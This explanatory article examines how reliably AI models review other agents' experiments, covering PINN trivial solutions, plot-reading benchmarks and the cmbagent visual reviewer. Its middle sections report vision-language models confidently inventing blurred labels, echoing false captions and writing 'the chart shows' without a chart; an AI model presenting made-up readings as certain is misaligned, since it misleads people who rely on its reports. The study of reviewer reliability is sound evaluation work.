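# Can a language model reliably review another model's experimental results?

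## What does a model do when it reviews another model's experiment?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A vision-language model, or VLM, also takes in images, so a person or a program can ask it what a plot shows. Researchers now build both into agents, which are programs in which a model writes code, runs it, examines the output and decides what to do next. Some of these agents do research. They run simulations, train networks and analyse data, and they can produce results faster than a person can review them, so their builders often have another model do the reviewing.

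A reviewing model acts as a judge when it accepts a result, rejects it or leaves it open, and as an advisor when it recommends a change. The system in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) has a Researcher agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a Code Fixer and a Criticizer, which both run on Claude Opus 4.6. These agents wrote, changed and ran training code by themselves in more than 220 experiments. It is hard to tell whether the critic in such a system is any good, because a wrong result can come with plausible numbers and plots.

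### What the outputs show and hide

Physics-informed neural networks make good examples here, since for many of their problems somebody already knows the right answer. Such a network solves a differential equation by training. It takes a position and a time and returns a value, u, and training penalises it for breaking the equation at sampled points and for missing the known values at the start and at the edges. The penalty, or loss, is a weighted sum:

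L = a·R + b·I + c·B

R is the mean squared violation of the equation, I is the mean squared error on the initial condition, and B is the mean squared error on the boundary. The experimenter picks the weights a, b and c. *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) states that the method encourages an answer close to a physically valid one but does not guarantee one.

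A loss curve plots L, or some other training or validation error, against training progress. It shows whether training is still progressing, has stalled or has diverged, but it doesn't show the separate terms that make up a summed loss. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a worked tutorial, separates these terms for an equation whose exact solution is y = e^(−t). The initial-condition term fell from 1.212 to below 10⁻⁵ by epoch 2,090, about 14% of the way through training. From roughly epoch 3,000, the curves for the total and the equation term were indistinguishable, and by the end the equation term was 979 times as large as the initial-condition term. For about four fifths of the run, then, the total in effect showed only the equation term. This did no harm in that run, but the total curve alone could not have established that. The tutorial also compares the network with the exact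 solution.

The residual measures how far a computed solution is from satisfying its equation. If the equation requires an expression to equal zero, the residual is the value the expression takes for that solution. Anyone can compute it at any point without knowing the exact solution. But a small residual doesn't show that a network has found the right solution, because most equations have many solutions and only the initial and boundary values pick one out. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) calls a wrong solution with a small residual "residual hallucination" and illustrates it with a network whose residual is almost zero while its temperature field is far from the exact one.

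An aggregate error metric, such as the mean squared error, reduces the difference between a prediction and a reference to one number. That number measures the overall size of the error but not its location. An error of 0.1 everywhere and an error of 1 on a hundredth of the domain, with none elsewhere, both give a mean squared error of 0.01. The uniform error may be tolerable, but the concentrated one may mean that the prediction is missing a shock wave.

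An error map shows where a predicted field differs from a reference solution, so somebody must already have the reference. A map of the residual looks much the same and needs no reference, but confusing the two is a serious mistake because a small residual doesn't guarantee a small error. In *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling*, Daw, Bu and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the convection equation, which describes an initial shape moving at a speed β. The equation part of the loss, which measures the residual, fell steadily at both β = 10 and β = 50. The error against the true solution fell at β = 10 but stayed flat at β = 50.

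Their explanation is that the correct solution has to spread inward from the points where the network knows the answer, and the spreading stops if interior points settle on a trivial solution first. Residuals are then small in both the correct and incorrect regions, and very large in the narrow strip between them. This is why the residual map at β = 50 has a hot spot in its bottom left corner. A reviewer who mistook it for an error map would conclude that the solution was wrong only in that corner, which is just where the spreading stopped. Some summary statistics can also reveal the problem. Daw and colleagues tracked the skewness and kurtosis of the residuals, which measure how lopsided and how heavy-tailed a distribution is, and both rose sharply at β = 50 but stayed fairly small at β = 10.

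### A good score on a wrong result

The extreme case needs no experiment at all. Burgers' equation is a simple model of a fluid in which shocks can form:

u_t + u·u_x − ν·u_xx = 0

The subscripts stand for derivatives in time and space, and ν is the viscosity. Suppose x runs from −1 to 1, the fluid starts as u(0, x) = −sin(πx), and u is held at zero at both ends. If a network outputs zero everywhere, every term on the left is zero, so R = 0 exactly. The output is also correct at both ends, so B = 0. Only the initial condition is wrong, and the mean of sin²(πx) over the interval is one half, so I = 0.5.

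Two of the three components are perfect, even though the network has done nothing to solve the problem. Whether the total loss shows this depends on the weight b. With b = 1, the loss sticks at 0.5, which should raise concern, but with b = 0.001 it is 0.0005, which looks like success on a loss curve.

Networks do drift towards answers of this sort, and *Learning in Sinusoidal Spaces with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) gives part of the reason. As a network gets wider, the slope of its output at the start of training shrinks towards zero, so a very wide network starts out nearly constant. Constants satisfy many equations, including the heat and wave equations. They also satisfy Burgers' equation, because each of its terms contains a derivative, but zero is the only constant that fits the boundary conditions.

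The same problem appears in work by Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, who gave it to a team of language models. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B, writes the loss function that trains the network. Another, a version of Meta's Llama 4, serves as "Policy Inspector" and decides whether an updated version of the writer may become the new reference version. In one instance the candidate loss drove the residual down to 10⁻⁶ while the error on the initial condition jumped to 10⁻¹, and the inspector refused the update. Jeon and colleagues identify this as the trivial solution u = 0. (They give only powers of ten, so the match with 0.5 is rough.)

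The inspector worked from numbers here, and the initial-condition error was listed separately. If it had seen only the residual, it would have had every reason to approve. It is less clear what the candidates' official score would have caught, because the paper describes that score in two ways. In the main text, a fixed evaluator that the agents cannot rewrite scores every candidate on the residual, the initial and boundary errors, and the distance from a high-resolution reference solution. An appendix defines the score as the candidate's own loss on fresh points. Under that definition, a network that outputs zero would get a nearly perfect score if its loss gave the initial condition almost no weight.

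### Four steps that can fail separately

A reviewer has to get four things right: reading the output, giving a verdict, naming a cause (the diagnosis) and choosing a change to correct it (the remedy). Suppose a reviewing model receives a plot of the three loss components from the zero network. It may misread the logarithmic axis and take the initial-condition error to be 0.0005 when it is 0.5. It may read every curve correctly but approve the result because the residual is so small. It may reject the result but blame too short a training run. Or it may recognise the zero solution but recommend checking the equation at more points, which doesn't help because zero satisfies the equation exactly at those points too. Giving the initial condition more weight would at least increase the penalty for the error.

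A single score for "review quality" mixes all of these together. It also rewards luck, since a reviewer can reject a bad result for a reason unrelated to its actual flaw. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly separates the skills involved in answering questions about charts, with one prompt for extracting the values, another for solving the problem with them and a third that asks for the answer directly. As the title suggests, a model that can do each part may still fail at the whole task.

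The Llama 4 inspector's work looks rather different when divided this way. Reading the results was easy because the values came as numbers, and the verdict was right. But the inspector's label for the problem, "Regression: IC error spike", only restates the symptom, and the explanation in terms of a trivial solution came from the researchers. As a remedy, the inspector kept the old reference version, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't repair the faulty loss function.

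### From tidy figures to correct results

Research agents first reviewed figures to check how they were presented. The first version of The AI Scientist, a 2024 system from the company Sakana AI and its academic partners that carries out machine-learning research and writes it up, had no vision model. The AI Scientist-v2 (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, April 2025) added one. This system explores a tree of experiments. At each node, a language model writes a plan and code, and the system runs the code. If the code crashes, the system marks the node "buggy". If the code runs, the system draws plots and sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It marks the node "buggy" if GPT-4o reports unclear labels, missing legends or misleading visualisations, and "non-buggy" otherwise.

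GPT-4o reviewed the figures again when the system wrote its paper. The prompt supplied the abstract, the figure, its caption and the sentences that mention it, and asked for a description followed by comments on the figure, the caption and the text. A reviewer could do all of this well for the zero solution and find nothing wrong, because the figure could be a clean plot of a flat line with labelled axes and a caption that describes a flat line. Another language model also filtered the experiments by choosing which nodes to pursue, using metrics and training dynamics as well as plots.

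Human reviewers scored one of the system's papers high enough for acceptance at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Yamada and colleagues then checked the paper themselves. One caption described a fall in final validation accuracy where the plot showed a rise in validation loss. The text called two models similar although the figure showed one at 100% accuracy, far above the other. The figure reviewer, GPT-4o, was meant to catch such mismatches between figures and text. It may have missed them, or the writing model may have failed to act on its comments.

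The worst problem was that test questions also appeared in the training data. No figure showed this, because a plot of test accuracy looks the same with or without the leak. The questions were short sums such as 3+4, and when the team regenerated the data ten times, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. Even that estimate looks low. The generating code uses nine digits, and with the two operators in the team's check that makes only 162 possible sums, so a thousand random training examples would cover nearly all of them. One can get about 57% by counting each distinct repeated sum once and dividing by the 200 test questions.

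Later systems give the reviewing model more to check. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes a version of The AI Scientist in which GPT-4o still criticises the figures, but may also object to nonsensical axes or poor generated examples, while OpenAI's o3 criticises the code. The paper nonetheless lists incorrect implementations of the main idea among the common failures. The agent in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) has an evaluator whose main job is to check whether the experiment implements the hypothesis and whether the statistics are valid. This is much closer to checking whether the result is correct, but giving a model that instruction doesn't show that it can follow it.

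### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Measuring a reviewer's reliability requires counting two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a faulty result that the reviewer approves, and a false alarm is a sound result that it flags as faulty. The detection rate is the share of faulty results that it flags. Suppose that 40 results are faulty and 60 are sound, and that the reviewer flags 30 of the faulty ones and 6 of the sound ones and approves the rest. Its detection rate is 75% (30 of 40), its false acceptance rate is 25% (10 of 40) and its false alarm rate is 10% (6 of 60). If the reviewer can also leave cases undecided, the detection and false acceptance rates may add up to less than 100%. None of these rates means much alone, since a reviewer that flags every result has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

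Averaging a reviewer's two error rates can hide which kind of error it makes more often. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer of whole papers on OpenAI's o4-mini and compared its decisions with those of a real conference. On papers from 2017 to 2024, it accepted 45% of those the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those the conference had accepted. For human reviewers, in an earlier experiment at a different conference, the corresponding figures were 17% and 52%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two groups, was 69% for the model and 66% for the humans, even though the model erred mostly by accepting papers and the humans mostly by rejecting them.

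A deeper problem with that comparison is that a conference decision is an opinion about a paper and does not establish that the results are correct. The workshop reviewers, for example, favoured the paper with the leaked test set. Measuring false acceptances requires knowing which results are faulty, including those nobody has noticed, and no such list exists for ordinary research.

Experimenters get around this by planting faults in an experiment that works. For example, they flip a sign in the equation, copy test data into the training set or drop the initial condition from the loss. They then know the right verdict and the cause, and they know that undoing the change will fix it, so a planted fault can test every step of a review. They also have to include unaltered copies of the experiment to count false alarms. The weakness of this method is that people only plant faults they can think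 of. The leak in the sums was an accident, caused by a generator with too few sums to draw on. A detection rate for planted faults applies to such accidents only to the extent that the planted faults resemble them.

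## Can models read scientific plots correctly?

A reviewing model that misreads a plot can only reach the right verdict by luck. Researchers therefore need to test plot reading separately, by showing a model a figure whose contents they already know and checking whether it describes the figure correctly.

The newest models read plots much better than earlier models did, though they still get many difficult ones wrong. On Surge AI's *Chartography*, a test using charts that professionals use at work, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at launch, with 45%. By late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 71.6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. The charts include survival curves from clinical trials, contour maps and Bode plots, which show how a system responds at different frequencies. Experts wrote the questions and set a tolerance for each answer.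 For example, they accept 100 to 101 cm for the median height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart.

At launch, models often followed the right curve but misread its value, for instance by placing a peak two gridlines too low. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and Surge AI found that it often preserved the original misreading.

Scores have also risen on *ChartMuseum*, a 2025 set of questions about real charts. Humans scored 93%, and the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.0%. Surge AI reports that several models now exceed 80%.

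Models may score higher on public tests if they saw the questions in training, and Surge AI has published all of its tasks. The evaluation company Mercor compared scores on CharXiv, a public test on charts from research papers, with scores on its own extended version. GPT-5.5 fell from 94.6% to 82.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 92.1% to 82.9%. These drops give some idea of how large the effect could be, though the new questions may also be harder. The rise on *Chartography* is more than twice as large as either drop, so most of it is probably real.

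### Reading off a whole curve

Most questions about charts need only a few values, but a loss curve can have hundreds. *EpiCurveBench* (Berkane and Majumder, 2026) gave models images of 1,000 real epidemic curves, which plot cases, hospital admissions or deaths over time, and asked for every data point. The median chart had 156 points.

Their score first aligns the model's series with the true one, allowing for small shifts in time. A pair of matched values costs almost nothing if the two differ by less than 1% of the axis range, and a full point if they differ by more. Every missing or surplus data point also costs a full point. Then:

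score = 1 − total cost / (matched pairs + unmatched points)

Suppose a curve has 100 points and a model returns 80 of them, 60 exactly right and 20 off by more than 1%. The score drops 20 percentage points for the bad values and 20 for the missing points, which leaves 60%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the full set, at 52.3%. GPT-5.2 scored 45.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.0%. All three are 2025 models. A value off by 1.5% of the axis range counts as entirely wrong, so these scores don't mean that half of each curve was useless. For the fairest human comparison, two people independently digitised 100 charts by clicking on each point in software. Their results agreed at 90.9% on the same measure, while the best model score on those charts was 69.4%.

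Imprecise values lowered the general-purpose models' scores by 20 to 30 percentage points. The other large loss came from missing data points, especially in long series, which models tended to cut short. Omitting the end of a series would be a serious fault in a reviewer of training runs, because a run can go wrong near the end.

Berkane and Majumder also let the models zoom and crop with Python code. This raised the score of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, from 27.5% to 29.5%, but lowered Gemini's from 52.3% to 48.0%. Where the tool hurt performance, it was mainly because the model cropped the chart into overlapping or incomplete pieces and so repeated or left out rows of data.

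### Where the coordinates get lost

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) looked inside three vision-language models to find out where misreadings arise. The models were LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B, all fairly small and with public weights. In each, a vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, an adapter converts those lists into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. An error could start in the encoder, in the language model or in the transfer of information between them.

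Their test, FUGU, uses 768 simple scatter plots, each with one to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number positions on a small grid. The models had to count the shapes, give a shape's coordinates, work out distances and averages, and find the highest or lowest point. All three models counted perfectly when there was one shape and failed every time when there were 16.

The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each shape's coordinates from the encoder's internal numbers. For all three encoders, the probes were right 100% of the time on combinations of coordinates they had not seen in training, so the encoders' numbers did contain the position. Yet LLaVA-OneVision gave the right position in only 41.9% of its answers and LLaMA-3.2 in 63.9%.

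The probes were less accurate inside the language models than in the encoders. Their accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never reached the encoder's level in LLaMA-3.2. It stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which was also the best of the three at giving positions (91.5%). This pattern suggests that the problem arises when information passes from the encoder to the language model.

Probes are limited evidence, however, because they can pick up on features that the model ignores, and when they fail, the model may still encode the information in a form too complex for a linear classifier. A second experiment strengthens the case. When Tartaglini and colleagues supplied the true coordinates as text, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially. Asking the models to list the coordinates themselves first improved performance slightly or made it worse. This suggests that the models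 had much of their difficulty getting the coordinates from the plot, although they still made mistakes when given the correct ones.

Supplying coordinates does not always help. The team also made plots of 16 to 128 points and asked about the overall pattern, such as whether the correlation was above 0.5 or which type of function fitted best. Supplying the true coordinates lowered accuracy on every one of these tasks. Judging the shape of a loss curve is more like these tasks than like finding one dot.

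Larger and newer models have mostly overcome the simple problem of reading positions. GPT-5 gave the right position every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 99.6% of the time. They did less well on overall patterns. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the questions about correlation, which have only two possible answers, and 80.8% of the questions about the type of function. Nobody outside the companies can probe these models in the same way, so the handoff finding applies only to the three open models. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) compares GPT-5 with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, and also found that changing the model helped more than changing the prompt.

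### Good descriptions and invented labels

A model that can't read part of a plot does less damage if it reports the problem. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using SciFigBench, a set of 250 figures from 187 research papers (99 bar charts, 99 line plots and 52 pie charts). The researchers ran eight models between March and May 2026 and published the results in August.

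The models first described each figure in a paragraph. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared the paragraph with the figure and an expert's description, using a checklist of 14 items for bar charts, 15 for line plots and 11 for pie charts. A program then turned the errors into penalties. A major error of accuracy or completeness costs 5 and a minor one costs 2, while unclear writing costs half as much. With P as the total penalty and N as the number of checklist items:

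score = max(0, 100 − 100·P / (5·N))

One major error on a line plot lowers the score by 6.7 points. GPT-5.2 had the best overall average, 91.6, but scored 87.8 on line plots, equivalent to nearly two major errors per plot. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 90.2 overall and 85.1 on line plots. The most common error was attaching a label, value or colour to the wrong element. On a plot of separate loss terms, that could mean reporting the residual as the initial-condition error.

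The models also answered 1,000 questions about the figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 81.0% right and GPT-5.2 got 78.4%. On questions about trends, turning points and anomalies, which matter most for a training curve, Gemini scored only 70.0% and GPT-5.2 only 72.0%.

For the blur test, the researchers made one label in each of 228 figures unreadable and asked a question whose answer depended on it. They chose labels that nobody could work out from the rest of the figure, and gave no hint that they had altered anything. When they blurred the category label "Academic Funding" in one chart, GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appears nowhere in the chart, and expressed no doubt.

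GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of these cases and flagged uncertainty in 8%. (The figures total more than 100% because a model can flag a label as unclear and still guess.) Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged uncertainty in 71%, and no other model did so in more than 19%. When models named an unrecoverable label, they were right only 5 to 14% of the time.

| Model | Description score (0–100) | Questions answered correctly | Admitted uncertainty about a blurred label | Resistance to false premises (0–1) | Resistance to false captions (0–1) |
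|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 78.4% | 8% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 81.0% | 71% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 48.5% | 19% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 58.4% | 15% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 51.0% | 7% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 40.6% | 7% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.1 | 27.2% | 8% | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 8.6% | 5% | 0.21 | 0.05 |

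### Why accuracy and honesty about gaps come apart

Part of the explanation is that ordinary tests don't reward a model for saying it can't read a label. When every label is legible, "I can't read this" is marked wrong, so a guess scores no worse and is sometimes right. Oamen and colleagues also blurred labels that a careful reader could infer, such as a missing number in a regular sequence on an axis. When the models filled in these labels, GPT-5.2 was right 59% of the time and Gemini 66%. Filling gaps is useful in such cases, but it produces made-up labels when the figure has no clue to the answer.

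The form of the request also affects whether models acknowledge that a label is unreadable. GPT-5.2 did so in 23% of its free descriptions, but only 8% of the time when asked about the label directly. Oamen and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness pushes models towards a definite answer, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Gemini acknowledged the problem more often under direct questions (71%) than in descriptions (59%), so direct questions don't push every model towards a definite answer.

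The description score also misses most made-up content. Human annotators checked 120 descriptions and found made-up content in 30, of which GPT-4o flagged only two. Even so, GPT-4o scored descriptions 15 points lower than the humans did on average, and GPT-5.2's 25.6 points lower. That 25.6-point gap is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's score of 91.6 on the full set. Human scores cannot exceed 100, so GPT-4o must have given GPT-5.2 at most 74.4 on the checked figures. The ranking of models may well hold, but the 91.6 deserves little weight.

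None of this shows how the models of autumn 2026 behave when they can't read something. *Chartography* scores only their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most candid model in the blur test, gets just 26.1% on it.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more informative. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, argue that a single confidence score mixes up whether the model saw the image correctly with whether it reasoned correctly. They trained models to state a separate confidence for each and combined the two with a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower number than a plain average is. For example, confidences of 0.3 in what the model saw and 0.9 in its reasoning give 0.45 instead of 0.6.

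The researchers had no labels for whether a model had seen an image correctly, so they estimated this, partly by hiding 80% of the image and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions hardly change, the model's description probably doesn't depend on the image. On a small Qwen3-VL model, their method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.421 to 0.098, compared with 0.167 for the best rival method. The thirteen benchmarks were mostly mathematics and general reasoning, so we don't yet know whether the improvement carries over to scientific plots.

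### The pull of captions and false premises

A reviewer usually gets a figure with text about it, and the text may be wrong. Oamen and colleagues rewrote the captions of 100 figures so that about 70% of each caption stayed true but two or three details were false. They counted how often a model's description matched the image on those details. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 89% of the time. Phi-4 Multimodal, a small Microsoft model, repeated the caption's false details 95% of the time.

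The two leaders, Gemini and GPT-5.2, rejected 94 to 95% of the wrong values but only 80% and 84%, respectively, of the false statements about trends. This is a problem for anyone who uses a model to check a paper's figures against its text, as The AI Scientist-v2 did with GPT-4o. Leaving captions out also has a drawback, because even the doctored ones made most models' descriptions more complete.

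A question can mislead a model in the same way. For each of the 250 figures, the researchers wrote one question about an element that didn't exist, one that assumed a wrong value and one that couldn't be answered from the figure. For example, they asked how a result compared with "the benchmark line" at 20 on a chart with no such line. A model scored 1 for rejecting the premise, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for accepting it.

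Overall, the models did worst on questions about invented elements. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.94 on unanswerable questions and 0.76 on wrong values, but 0.63 on elements that weren't in the figure. Gemini scored 0.88 on those questions and GPT-5.2 scored 0.77. The models might have done worse if the prompt hadn't told them to say clearly when something was not in the figure. So asking a reviewing model "Why does the validation loss rise after epoch 50?" may produce an explanation even if the loss doesn't rise. Asking what the validation loss does after epoch 50 is safer.

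### Correct readings and unsupported conclusions

A model can also identify every element of a plot correctly and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) used heat maps to show which image regions most influenced the answers of four open models, and found that the models could locate the key parts of a chart accurately. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless cites that study as evidence that models draw unsupported conclusions from elements they have identified correctly.

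Lee and colleagues saw something similar when 20 people with no training in data visualisation used ChatGPT to make and interpret charts. Across 60 sessions, some of ChatGPT's findings had no basis in the charts it had drawn, and it sometimes wrote "the chart shows" when it had produced no chart at all. The participants recorded 11 incorrect findings, 10 of them involving badly designed charts, which make it harder for a person to catch the model's mistakes.

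Reading a plot correctly sometimes requires a convention that experts know. One *Chartography* question asks for the size of a stone apron that protects the ground below a drainage pipe, at a flow below the range plotted for that pipe. Engineers use the lowest plotted value in such cases. Most models extended the curve, and none applied this convention.

Conversely, models can get the general picture right and the details wrong. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of materials-science plots in which models identified axes, legends and overall trends but invented or omitted data points where markers overlapped. A correct summary of a plot is therefore weak evidence that a model has read the values correctly.

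A correct answer may even be weak evidence that the model used the plot. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) separates whether an answer matches the chart from whether it matches the facts, which a single accuracy score merges. When the chart agrees with what a model already knows, a right answer could come from either source. Only a chart that contradicts the facts can show which one the model used. Earlier studies disagree on how much models rely on prior knowledge. One found that GPT-4V probably relied on it rarely, while another, which used altered charts, found that GPT-4o and Gemini did rely on it. Most training curves fall, so a model that expected every curve to fall would usually describe the trend correctly but would fail on a run that diverged.

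## Does seeing the plot help more than reading the numbers?

Models sometimes misread plots, and an agent that has just run an experiment could give a reviewing model the numbers behind the plot instead. In a small test, *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) found that images worked better than numbers. A larger test from October 2026 found little difference overall.

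### How cmbagent reviews a plot

Gandhi and colleagues added a visual reviewer to cmbagent, a team of agents that plans and carries out scientific data analyses. Four of the agents write and run the code. Each new plot sets off a review:

1. GPT-4o reads the description of the task and writes a rubric, a list of features that a correct plot should have.
2. A VLM called the Plot Judge compares the plot with the rubric and also checks that it is clear and complete. It doesn't see the code. It answers "continue" or "retry", and lists any problems.
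3. After a "retry", an agent called the Plot Debugger reads the list and the code and proposes fixes. Its instructions tell it to look for root causes, since one mistake can produce several symptoms.
4. The coding agents receive the faulty code, the problems and the fixes, and draw the plot again. The loop ends when the judge approves or after a set number of rounds.

The judge never sees the code, so plausible code can't lead it to accept a wrong plot. The rubric is hidden from the coding agents, so they can't easily tailor the plot to it, although the list of problems may reveal some of the expected values.

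### A scaling factor applied twice

In the first example, cmbagent had to plot the power spectrum of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The temperature of this radiation varies slightly across the sky, and the spectrum shows how strongly it varies at each angular scale. The multipole, ℓ, stands for the scale, with larger values for smaller patches of sky. Cosmologists usually plot a rescaled version of the raw spectrum C_ℓ:

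D_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ+1)·C_ℓ / 2π

The rubric placed the first peak near ℓ = 220, with a height of about 5,600 squared microkelvins. It also described the next two peaks and how the spectrum fades at high ℓ. The judge answered "retry" after finding that the plotted values were orders of magnitude too high, the first peak was near ℓ = 900 and the relative heights of the later peaks were wrong.

The debugger traced all of this to line 29 of the code. CAMB, the program that computes the spectrum, had returned D_ℓ, which already includes the factor ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π, and the script multiplied by that factor again. After the coding agents corrected this, the plot matched the theory and the judge approved it.

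The judge's verdict, diagnosis and remedy were all correct, but it probably misread the plot slightly, mistaking a later peak, now much taller, for the first one. The extra factor is about 7,700 at ℓ = 220 and 129,000 at ℓ = 900, so it enlarges later peaks far more than the first. But it grows too smoothly to move the first peak to ℓ = 900.

Catching this error didn't require an image either. The values were thousands of times too large, so comparing the largest one with 5,600 would have been enough. Gandhi and colleagues report no other example of a correction, and their benchmark tests a different mode of the system.

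### A dip in a spectral line

The other mode, discovery mode, treats departures from theory as possible findings instead of errors. The user has to choose the mode in advance. In discovery mode the VLM, now called the Plot Scientist, can answer "explore". Another agent, which never sees the images, then proposes three to five analyses, including the original one, and a measure for comparing them.

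The example concerns a spectral line, which is light that a gas emits at a characteristic frequency. The motion of the gas spreads the line out, often into a single bell-shaped peak, or Gaussian. Gandhi and colleagues generated data for a line with self-absorption, where gas in front absorbs light from the middle of the line and leaves a dip. Without telling cmbagent how they had generated the data, they asked it whether a single Gaussian could explain them.

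The Plot Scientist noticed the dip in the middle and a "W" shape in the residuals, which reached 15 times the noise level. It suggested two possible causes, self-absorption or emission with two peaks. The system then fitted five models: the single Gaussian, two independent Gaussians, a symmetric pair, a broad Gaussian with absorption in the middle, and a hybrid with two emission components and one absorption component. It compared them using the Bayesian information criterion:

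BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. A lower score is better, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to offset its penalty.

The single Gaussian did worse by more than 6,000. The two models with only a pair of peaks missed the dip in the middle. The self-absorption model and the hybrid both captured every feature, but the Plot Scientist judged from a BIC difference of 17 that the hybrid's extra component wasn't justified. It correctly chose the self-absorption model, and the residuals of the final fit looked random.

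Selecting by BIC alone would have led to the same model. The plot could still have helped earlier, in deciding which models to try. But this example is the fourth task in the benchmark, and every version of cmbagent that reviewed text instead of images solved it too.

### The ten-task benchmark

In each of the ten tasks, the system receives a dataset and an accepted model that doesn't fit it, and must propose a better model. Gandhi and colleagues made the datasets themselves and ran nine configurations once on each task.

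Three configurations ran the coding agents without a reviewer, on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.1, and solved 20 to 30% of the tasks. Four configurations added a review of printed statistics and solved 40 to 50%. The last two used GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro to review plots and solved 70% and 80%. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones now outperform them.

The fairest comparison keeps the workflow, the coding model and the reviewing model the same and changes only whether the reviewer sees plots or text. With plots instead of text, GPT-4o's score rose from five tasks to seven and Gemini's from five to eight.

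| What the data really contained | Solved with no review (of 3) | Solved with text review (of 4) | Solved with image review (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Oscillation that dies away | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2. Oscillation with a changing frequency | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3. Spectral line with two peaks | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4. Spectral line with self-absorption | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 5. Spectral line split into close components | 0 | 0 | 1 |
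| 6. Epidemic with waning immunity | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 7. Epidemic that changes people's behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Cosmic spectrum with an altered spectral index | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 9. Polarisation spectrum in place of a temperature spectrum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Cosmic spectrum with an altered Hubble constant | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only tasks 2 and 5 needed images, since no configuration solved them without any. The other gains came on tasks 6 and 8, which some text reviewers also solved. No configuration solved task 7 or 9.

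### What the statistics left out

The text reviewers often overlooked patterns in the residuals when the average values agreed with theory. For example, suppose one fit leaves the residuals +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1 and another leaves +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so a reviewer can't tell them apart from these two statistics. But the first set dips in the middle, which a plot would show at once.

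Statistics can also show that a model is wrong without suggesting a better one. In task 2, a measure of fit would show that a wave with a constant frequency fits the data badly. A plot would also show the data drifting out of step with the fitted wave, which suggests that the frequency is changing.

These are weaknesses of the particular statistics, not of numbers in general. A statistic that compares neighbouring residuals would detect the dip in the first set, but someone has to think of computing it, whereas a plot can show patterns that nobody thought to test for. The benchmark therefore gives the plot an advantage by comparing it with only a short summary of the data.

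### How much ten tasks can show

With one run per task, a single lucky run can raise a score by ten percentage points. For example, the coding agents on GPT-4.1 solved task 10 with no review, but the same model failed it when cmbagent added a planner and a text reviewer. Gemini solved three tasks with images that it failed with text, and it solved none with text that it failed with images. If images made no difference and each of those three results were a coin toss, all three would favour images one time in eight. GPT-4o had two such tasks, so the chance is one in four.

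Agents' results do vary this much between runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in agents' scores to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, even on a large set of programming tasks. Gandhi and colleagues call their results an initial proof of concept.

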